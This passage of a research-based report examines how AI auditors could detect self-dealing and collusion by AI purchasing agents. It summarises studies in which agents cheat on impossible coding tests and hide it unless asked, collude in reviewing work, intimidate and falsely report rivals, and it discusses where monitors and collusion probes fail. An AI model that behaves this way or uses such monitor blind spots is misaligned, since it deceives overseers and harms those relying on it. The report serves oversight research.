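| What the retailer told P to do | P's log of its instructions | The retailer's own copy of the signed mandate |
| Whether C delivered | Receipts signed by P and C | The retailer's records of the forecasts it used |
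| Why P chose C | P's written reasoning | A's and B's records of the quotes they gave |

The outside records on who controls C are the hardest to get, because banks and cloud companies are unlikely to show a customer's details to a private auditor without a court order. A and B may have no quotes on record if P never asked them for one. The retailer can fill that gap cheaply by requesting a quote from each of them every day, through an account that P's operator doesn't know about.

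## Would an AI auditor share the blind spots of the agents it checks?

People can't check agents' payments one by one. At a minute each, one month of x402 payments on Base would take one person about 97 years of full-time work. An *AI auditor*, an AI system that examines other agents' transactions and records, then reports suspected misconduct, could read every payment as it arrives. But suppose C advertises its forecasts as faster, and purchasing agent P accepts that the speed is worth an extra 3 cents. An auditor that runs on a similar model may find the same claim convincing.

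### What independence means for a model

Human auditors are supposed to be independent of their clients. Among other things, they may not have a financial interest in a client, such as shares, or review their own work, such as accounts they prepared.

An AI auditor owns no shares, but its developer might have a stake in what it finds. If the same developer also supplies P's model, it could lose a customer over a finding against P. This conflict is familiar, and the rule for human auditors covers it fairly well.

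The ban on reviewing one's own work is harder to apply. A new copy of P's model with no memory of the purchase didn't make it, but might well have made the same decision. Even models from different developers may have learned from much of the same text. Human auditors also study the same textbooks, which isn't considered a conflict of interest. Whether a shared model, developer or training set should disqualify an AI auditor depends on how much the overlap affects the audit's results.

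### Leniency towards familiar work

Models go easier on actions they have just taken. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as changing code or forwarding confidential documents. A model rated the action either in the conversation where it had taken it or in a new one, where the action was presented as outside material. For code, the chance that a model rated a working change above a faulty one (the AUC) was 0.99 in a new conversation and 0.89 when the model gave the rating in the same reply as the change. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve unsafe code that they had written after reading planted instructions.

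The code's position in the conversation mattered, while telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself. An easy remedy is therefore for the auditor to open P's records in a new session. An operator that asks P at the end of each day whether its purchases were fair will get a much less reliable answer.

The evidence is mixed on whether models are lenient towards separate copies or relatives of themselves. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly less likely to give a failing grade to answers from their own model family. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found no sign that a judge favoured accounts written by the same model.

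Some apparent favouritism may just be shared error. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models graded the answers of 39 others without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test. A grader will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. An auditor that values speed at 3 cents will likewise approve P's purchases, whichever model made them.

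### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random guesses. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random guesses.

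Sharing a developer explained little of this agreement, raising it by 2 to 7 percentage points, while sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, even when comparing only models from different developers. A retailer that buys its auditor from a different company therefore avoids the financial conflict but probably keeps most of the shared errors.

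Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail on the same items. They converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

equivalent judges = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

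For three judges with a correlation of 0.56, that is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. On 400 pairs of answers, the results were:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Five small models with downloadable weights | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

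The correlation between a leading model and a small one was only 0.07, so combining the two kinds adds a lot of independent evidence. But the three best judges had the most accurate majority vote on this test, at 93% compared with 92% for all eleven. On 300 pairs about safety, all eleven did better, at 71% compared with 68% for the three.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their shared errors made them equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and many of the questions divided those people, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable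 readings. Human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure, so people also share errors, but fewer.

### What a second auditor adds

Suppose two AI auditors each miss 20% of self-dealing suppliers. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, about what Hossain and colleagues found for the GPT, Claude and Grok judges on safety questions, the share that both miss is:

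0.20² + 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.04 + 0.096 = 13.6%

The first auditor misses 200 of 1,000 guilty suppliers. An independent second auditor would catch 160 of those, but one whose errors are correlated with the first auditor's would catch only 64.

A weaker auditor can be the better choice if it fails on different cases. Suppose the second auditor misses 35% of guilty suppliers, but its errors have a correlation of only 0.07 with the first one's. About 8% of guilty suppliers would then get past both auditors, well below 13.6%. The weaker auditor would probably raise more false alarms, though, so someone would have to check more of its reports.

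Shared errors also weaken the rule that a payment must fail two tests before anyone investigates. In the earlier example of a million payments, 89% of alerts were correct when the two tests were independent. If both their misses and their false alarms had a correlation of 0.6, the tests would give 864 correct alerts and about 6,030 false ones, so only 13% of alerts would be correct.

These correlations come from judging answers, and nobody seems to have measured them on audits. The overlap in auditors' misses might be smaller or larger. Comparing the auditors' reports won't show how large it is, because two auditors that miss the same problem will agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a consistent error shared by models leaves no contradiction to find. Measuring the overlap requires cases with known answers.

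### Tests on real fraud cases

*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models using the SEC's enforcement cases against 84 companies. Of 294 misleading passages from company reports, GPT-5.5 recognised 4% as misleading. The best model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, recognised 24.5%.

The task was harder than a real audit because the models saw only the passage, and such passages are often misleading because they leave out a fact. An auditor would ask for the underlying records. When the models also had the original and corrected accounts for 34 cases, they rejected management's explanation 97% to 100% of the time. But management's explanation was wrong in every case, so a program that always answered "misleading" would have scored 100% on both tasks. The study therefore gives no false-positive rate. Its third task, sorting frauds into five types, is more informative.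 GPT-5.5 got 52% right, compared with 37% for always choosing the most common type.

AI does better when it can learn from labelled examples. *SAGE* (2026) describes AI agents that study a dataset, choose a statistical method and improve the resulting fraud detector. Their detectors beat those of human experts across five datasets. No comparable set of confirmed cases exists for self-dealing by agents, so auditors can't yet use this approach to look for suppliers like C.

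Following money through a case is slower than scoring a payment. *AMLBench* (2026) tests AI agents on investigating money laundering after real cryptocurrency incidents. GPT-6 Astra used 0.1 million tokens (pieces of text) on the Cashio incident and 7.1 million on the Bybit incident. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, the Bybit investigation would have cost about $36, which is far too much for checking a 13-cent payment but very little for investigating a supplier that overcharges by $300 a day. An AI auditor would therefore need a cheap test to choose which suppliers to investigate fully, as a human team does.

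Published evaluations often leave out what a retailer would most want to know. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes a system whose developers tested it on 500 credit-card fraud investigations. They checked whether it recovered the evidence and reasoned consistently, but did not focus on whether its stated confidence was justified or how it handled attempts to deceive it.

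### Monitoring agents that collude

Nakamura and colleagues tested an AI monitor in their simulated software team, where two agents had a private channel and instructions to maximise their joint score. The monitor read the channel and posted anything it flagged on the team's public board. Over 40 paired runs, monitoring cut the colluders' average advantage from 3.80 points to 0.42. The 95% interval for the reduction was 0.71 to 6.06 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

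The monitor and the colluders both ran on GPT-5.4-mini, so sharing a model did not prevent detection here. But the task was easy, because the monitor could read the private messages and had a description of what to look for. It was also told to flag any private agreement about who does which task, even a harmless one, so it would have flagged two honest colleagues dividing up their work.

This kind of monitor has nothing to read if nobody knows the channel exists. P and C may not even need a channel, since a rule that ranks C first is enough. In either case, the auditor has to rely on prices, ownership and the path of the money.

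Another of the team's experiments suggests a defence that doesn't depend on finding the channel. Some agents spread a false claim that a colleague was unavailable for meetings. Without a check, 8 of 40 agents believed it, but none did when every agent could see a reliable record of the colleague's calendar. For P, the equivalent would be an independent record of what A and B charge.

### Three ways a test can mislead

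Researchers have also tried to detect collusion with *probes*, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. Some have reported nearly perfect scores, but *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) shows that three flaws in the tests can produce such scores. In the paper's main simulation, committees of three to eight agents discussed a choice between two options for four rounds and then voted. One option was fair, and some members had secret instructions to push through the other.

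**The test material may reveal the answer.** Earlier researchers scored their probes after the vote and counted a case as collusion only if the colluders had voted for the unfair option. A rule that checked for that vote, without using AI, reached an AUC of 0.99. On material from before the vote, the rule detected nothing, and the AUC of AI judges reading the discussion fell from 0.97 to 0.67. A forensic auditor may legitimately use outcomes, since a completed overpayment is evidence. But if every planted fraud in a test succeeded, the test doesn't show whether the auditor would notice one in time to stop it.

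**The monitor may detect the instruction to collude rather than the collusion itself.** In the earlier tests, all of the colluders and none of the honest agents had been told to collude. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused. One published probe could not distinguish refusers from colluders (AUC 0.46, where 0.5 is chance). A reconstruction of another detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. The researchers' own best probe separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text. An auditor trained on purchasing agents that were told to cheat could also miss an agent that drifted into favouring one seller without being told to.

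Probes easily beat monitors that read the conversation, but those monitors may have had nothing to find. In 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the unfair option in public before the vote. Even a program given every member's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a threshold where 1% of honest groups set off a false alarm. It is fairer to compare a monitor with the best result anyone could get from the same records. If P's files never mention who owns C, an auditor that reads them and reports nothing hasn't necessarily read them badly.

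With these flaws removed, a probe trained on agents' free choices caught 45% of attempts at the same 1% false-alarm rate. Most of the agents ran on one mid-sized model. A probe also needs access to a model's internal activity, which developers of closed models rarely give outsiders. A threshold that gave 1% false alarms on one task gave 2.5% or 4% on another, so a retailer would have to recalibrate an auditor on its own honest suppliers. Agents that know about a monitor may adapt to it, so its test performance may not last.

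### Dividing an audit among several agents

A large audit would probably use a team of agents, with one checking prices, another tracing ownership and a third following the money. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can be less careful in teams than alone. In one task, either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers built a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep costs under $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

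The teams left more sepsis cases undetected to save money than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they noticed it. These three differences statistically explained 84% of the gap.

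Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a *safety lead*, one agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. A safety lead alone worked for three of the five models but gave uneven results for the other two. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller and the explanation fit less well.

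The study covers only Claude models and no audits, and the researchers used another Claude model to judge whether the agents had tested and fixed their work. Even so, a similar problem could arise in an audit team. The agent that checks prices may see C's 3-cent premium and assume that the ownership check will deal with it, while the agent that checks ownership finds no link and closes the case. One agent should be responsible for deciding whether C is an honest supplier, and should be able to reopen any part of the work.

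### Where an AI auditor has the advantage

An imperfect AI auditor could still improve on current practice. External auditors usually examine only a sample of transactions, and in ACFE's survey they were seldom the first to find a fraud. An AI auditor can read every order, quote and payment without tiring.

An AI auditor is also much easier to test than a human one. Nobody can make a human auditor work through thousands of invented frauds, but Mohsin and Rahman ran 3,976 simulated discussions for their study. If an AI auditor misses 200 of 1,000 planted cases, its true miss rate on cases of that kind is probably between 17.5% and 22.5%. If it missed the same share of only 20 cases, the margin would be about 18 percentage points either way. The retailer can repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model.

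Planted cases also show which mistakes two auditors share. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for this purpose. The retailer could give the 200 cases that its first auditor missed to several candidates and choose the one that catches the most, even if another has a better overall score. It would also need honest cases to measure false alarms.

If a model similar to the auditors generates the planted cases, it may leave out the same schemes that the auditors would miss. Some cases should therefore come from real investigations, complaints by honest suppliers, and people whose job is to devise frauds that the models leave out.

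## What would make self-dealing unprofitable when AI audits AI?

An audit deters self-dealing only if the operator expects to lose more by getting caught than it gains by cheating. Suppose a crooked deal gains the operator *g*. An auditor examines a share *p* of all deals and recognises a share *d* of the crooked ones it examines. If the auditor catches the operator, the operator loses the gain and also pays a penalty, *F*. Cheating doesn't pay when:

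p × d × (g + F) > g

If a crooked deal gains the operator $100, and the auditor examines 5% of deals and detects 80% of the crooked ones it examines, it catches 4% of all crooked deals. The operator gets away with 24 deals for each one the auditor catches, so the penalty has to exceed the $2,400 gained from those 24. If the auditor examines every deal, a penalty above $25 is enough.

Smaller penalties also cost honest traders less. If the auditor wrongly flags 1% of the honest deals it examines, the $25 penalty costs an honest trader an average of 25 cents a deal. The $2,400 penalty costs $1.20 a deal, even though the auditor examines only one deal in twenty.

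In the forecasting example, the operator gains $300 a day by having purchasing agent P buy from C, its hidden affiliate. To make this unprofitable, the penalty has to exceed $7,200 if the auditor checks a random 5% of days, or $75 if it checks every day. The penalty could be lower still if the auditor reviews past payments after identifying C and the retailer recovers all the overcharges. An AI auditor could do the review cheaply, but the records must still exist, and the retailer can recover the overcharges only if the operator still has the money.

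### The operator chooses the scheme

A detection rate of 80% is an average over many schemes, but the operator needs only one that works. Suppose the auditor detects 90% of plainly inflated prices but only 1% of those disguised as a charge for speed. An operator with access to the auditor's model could test both and pick the speed charge. Even if the auditor examined every deal, the penalty for a $100 gain would have to exceed $9,900. If the auditor never detects the scheme, no penalty is large enough. More audits of the same kind wouldn't help, so the retailer would need a different test, such as getting its own quotes from the independent suppliers, A and B.

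People don't always respond to penalties as the formula predicts, either. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a well-known study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of being late.

### Who should pay the penalty?

Penalising the agent itself is unlikely to work reliably. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) put ten agents running on a Grok model in a simulated town where they could work, vote, steal and attack one another. An agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating another and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. But the agents reported only about a third of crimes. Even with a signed record to prove the reports, the expected loss was about 69 points, less than the gain from intimidation. The penalty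 for a proven report would have had to exceed about 240 points to make intimidation unprofitable.

A larger penalty might not have stopped the main offender. This agent, whose profile included an instruction to create conflict, committed 86% of the crimes and typically offended again within an hour of game time after a sanction. In its reasoning, it treated reports as more conflict. The other nine agents committed 11 crimes when the signed record supplied the proof and 28 when proof depended on witnesses. This difference may reflect deterrence or the wording of the agents' instructions, which also described how certain proof was.

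Announcing an audit can change behaviour even without a penalty. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, and the model cheated on 22 of 60. When its instructions said that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, it cheated on 8. A plain instruction not to write special cases for the tests reduced that to 1. The notice didn't threaten consequences, so it may have worked mainly by reminding the model what the user wanted.

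Other experiments found weaker effects. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, told some teams of agents that a human auditor reviewed their chat. The share of agents that broke a rule against discussing their tasks in the chat rose from 3.2% to 6.3%, perhaps because some wanted the auditor to know about a faulty test. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), mentioning an auditor changed what some agents thought about more than what they did. DeepSeek considered the risk of detection in 53% of the episodes in which it cheated, up from 18% without the mention. A notice costs nothing, so the retailer might as well use one, but it shouldn't rely on it.

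Penalties work better on simple programs that learn from every reward than on language models. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites a simulation in which collusion among such pricing programs fell almost to zero as the penalty rose. A language model doesn't normally retrain after each purchase, so a fine could affect P only through its instructions or memory.

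The operator is usually the right party to penalise, because it receives the money and can change P's ranking rule. But the operator might close down and return under a new name. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer could similarly make slight changes to a sanctioned model and release it as a new one.

The retailer could guard against this by requiring the operator to leave a deposit with a third party. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, tested deposits on language models deciding whether to collude. With the randomness in the models' answers turned off, they always colluded when there was no deposit. Gemini stopped when the deposit reached 1,000, ten times the payment for a task, and DeepSeek stopped at 2,000. With more randomness, deterring all the models took 3,000 to 4,000.

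The developer should pay if it profits, for example because its model steers buyers towards the developer's products. Fining the developer for a scheme that P's operator devised would make little sense, because the developer may have been unable to see it. If P drifted into renting computers for its own ends, perhaps nobody profited. Making the operator cover the loss would give it a reason to supervise P, but someone would still have to correct P by changing its instructions or training.

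### When collusion outlasts its reward

Agents may keep colluding after it stops being profitable. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested pairs of agents that checked each other's work on computer code. A rule let an agent accept its partner's work only if it had received the complete log of that work. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long and a message could hold only 200, so following the rule meant rejecting everything. But agents earned 10 points for each correct verdict, and accepting usually earned more points than rejecting. Cahyono counted a round as collusive if both agents accepted.

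Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued from that point under different conditions. Each of the three models supplied 15 histories. These are the shares of later rounds that were collusive:

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
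| Reward continues, with an unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and one agent is new | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues and one agent is new | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The result for a new partner without a reward is weaker than it looks, because although the newcomers always refused, the agents they joined still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of their verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, collusion soon returned. Within five rounds, 13 of 15 Gemini pairs with one experienced colluder had colluded twice, compared with 4 of 15 pairs in which both agents were new.

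The penalty results don't refute the deterrence condition. If the 10 points came off the reward, accepting good work earned nothing, the same as rejecting it, so an agent that cared only about points had little reason to change. The audit message made a large difference for GPT-6-Luna and a small one for the other models, which suggests that an agent needs to know what a penalty is for.

Fraud is also too strong a word for this behaviour. Accepting a summary is a sensible response to a rule that nobody can follow, as Cahyono partly acknowledges. When the agents could send complete logs, the colluders went back to proper checking and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

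The setting wasn't a market, but memory could matter for P. Its record of past orders might lead it to keep buying from C even after the operator deletes the rule that ranks C first. Deleting only part of the memory may not help, since collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part that Cahyono tried. The retailer should therefore save a copy of P's memory as evidence and then clear P's entire memory.

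### Practices from human enforcement

Idowu and colleagues sort human measures against collusion into five groups: sanctions, leniency, monitoring, market design and governance. They propose AI versions of each but don't test them. Experiments by others show how well some of them might work.

Random audits are useful because the operator can't prepare for them and because they remove a reason to hide information. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose which of several reports to file. Models that could see the payoffs overwhelmingly left things out when the risk of an audit depended on the report, and overwhelmingly told the truth when the risk was the same for every report. They were truthful much less often when they had to work out the payoffs themselves. If the retailer audits P only when P reports an unusual price, the operator has a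 reason to keep unusual prices out of the reports.

Regulators rotate staff so that inspectors don't grow too close to the companies they oversee. Rotating agents seems to achieve less when the reward remains. When Cahyono replaced one colluder with a different company's model, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. Giving P a new model wouldn't stop purchases from C either. The operator could give the new model the same ranking rule, so the retailer would have to change operators.

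Under separation of duties, for example, the team that tunes an agent doesn't also decide what counts as suspicious. In another of their experiments, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the town's agents among three organisations and put one in charge of the platform, its log and all complaints. When they programmed this host to cheat, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes and upheld none of the 42 complaints agents filed. It also upheld all 55 of its own false reports against the other organisations' agents. When each organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions.

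As the researchers say, most of that follows from the design. Two of them designed the protocol behind the shared record. The protocol blocks actions that a rule can define in advance, such as theft. A purchase from C is an ordinary permitted payment, so the protocol wouldn't block it, though the record would preserve the evidence.

Planted test cases can give an auditing firm a reason to do its work properly. Suppose a thorough check costs the firm $1 per supplier, and the retailer secretly makes one supplier in 100 a planted fraud. A careful auditor catches 80% of these, while one that skips the check catches none. Skipping therefore saves $1 and adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of missing a planted case:

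1 / (0.01 × 0.80) = 125

A penalty above $125 for each missed case makes skipping unprofitable. The firm's fee would have to allow for the cases that even a careful auditor misses.

### Agents as informants

Tips expose more human fraud than any other source, so it would help if agents reported one another. Competition authorities encourage reports by offering immunity to the first cartel member to confess. According to Idowu and colleagues, the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel.

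Leniency works only if the conspirators have separate interests. If A and B colluded on prices, each might confess for fear that the other would confess first. P and C have the same operator, so neither gains by exposing the other. The retailer could offer leniency to an engineer at the operator instead.

Rewards and anonymity seem to make agents more willing to report. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, removing the reward raised GPT's collusion rate from 53% to 67% at a deposit of 500. Removing anonymity raised DeepSeek's rate from 63% to 85% at a deposit of 1,000. Retaliation is a realistic worry, since criminals in the simulated town attacked agents that had reported them.

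Without a reward, whether an agent reports cheating depends heavily on the model. Ozer and colleagues placed agents in teams with a scripted teammate that admitted to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports, compared with 0% to 20% for five other models. One of those five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the teammate's message and so had nothing to report. Telling the agents about an auditor made no reliable difference (31% reported the cheating when told, compared with 29% when not told). The Claude models also never cheated in this experiment, so the agents most likely to report cheating were the ones that least needed monitoring.

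Agents in larger groups may be less reliable informants. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), five leading models reported a deleted log entry in all 180 runs when they had one teammate. Claude Opus and Claude Fable incorrectly reported that nothing was wrong more often with sixteen teammates than with four or eight.

Asking an agent for a report is sometimes enough to reveal cheating. In all 55 cases where a Claude model cheated in Ghosh's main study, it disclosed the special case when asked for a final report. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 cases. However, P could disclose only information it has, which may not include who owns C.

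Dishonest agents can also turn a reporting system against their rivals. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated competition in social media marketing, chatbot services and fishing. Half the agents in each simulation were badly behaved, in some cases because they had been trained on unrelated bad advice and insecure code. A single report was enough to remove an agent. In marketing and chatbots, the agents trained this way filed many false reports, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In fishing, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because removing agents that overfished left more fish for everyone else.

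The most consistent remedy was to track each reporter's credibility and make every false report cost more than the one before:

credibility = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Here *v* is the number of reports that a check confirmed, *f* is the number it rejected, and *k* sets how severe the penalty is. With k = 3, a new reporter starts at 0.67, falls to 0.33 after one false report and to 0.17 after two. It then needs eight confirmed reports to get back to 0.50. This method ranked first or second in 11 of 12 settings. Removing anyone who filed a false report worked very well in some settings but punished honest mistakes.

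A reporter with a ruined record could start again at 0.67 under a new name, so cheap identities weaken this defence too. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, reporters pay a deposit, which they lose if the report proves false. But a large reward can make lying worthwhile. If the reward is four times the deposit, a false report is profitable on average whenever it has more than a 20% chance of success. The retailer should therefore treat A's complaint about C as a reason to check C's prices, not as proof.

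### Who appoints and pays the auditor?

Companies normally pay for their own audits, so a dishonest company can look for a more lenient auditor. In the COSO study by Beasley and colleagues, companies accused of fraud had changed auditors more than twice as often as similar companies. Of the accused companies that switched, 60% did so during the fraud and 40% just before it began. Some companies may have wanted an auditor who would ask fewer questions, but some auditors may have left because they were suspicious.

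An operator could shop for an AI auditor much faster, by privately running several on its own records and hiring one that finds nothing. If each of ten auditors has an 80% chance of spotting the scheme and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one misses it is:

1 − 0.80¹⁰ = 89%

Shared errors would lower that figure, but the operator would still have a better chance than with an auditor that someone else chose.

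AI auditors may be fairly good at resisting direct pressure. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), no model gave in significantly when a client asked for a lower estimate, and a career incentive led most of them to escalate the matter. However, the pressure was mild and the study covered only one auditing task. An operator that can replace the auditor also doesn't need to persuade it.

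The retailer should therefore choose and pay the auditor itself, rather than accept one bundled with P. The retailer loses money to C, so it wants the auditor to find the scheme. This arrangement doesn't work if the retailer is the suspect, for example because it inflates its revenue by trading with itself. A marketplace or regulator could then assign an auditor at random and pay for it with a small fee on all traders.

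Some AI developers have begun to give outside examiners access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which publish independently on an agreed range of subjects, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

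The White House has also set deadlines under a voluntary agreement with six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies will hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. All these arrangements concern the developers' safety practices, not agents' trades, so they wouldn't require anyone to check who owns C or whether its prices are fair.
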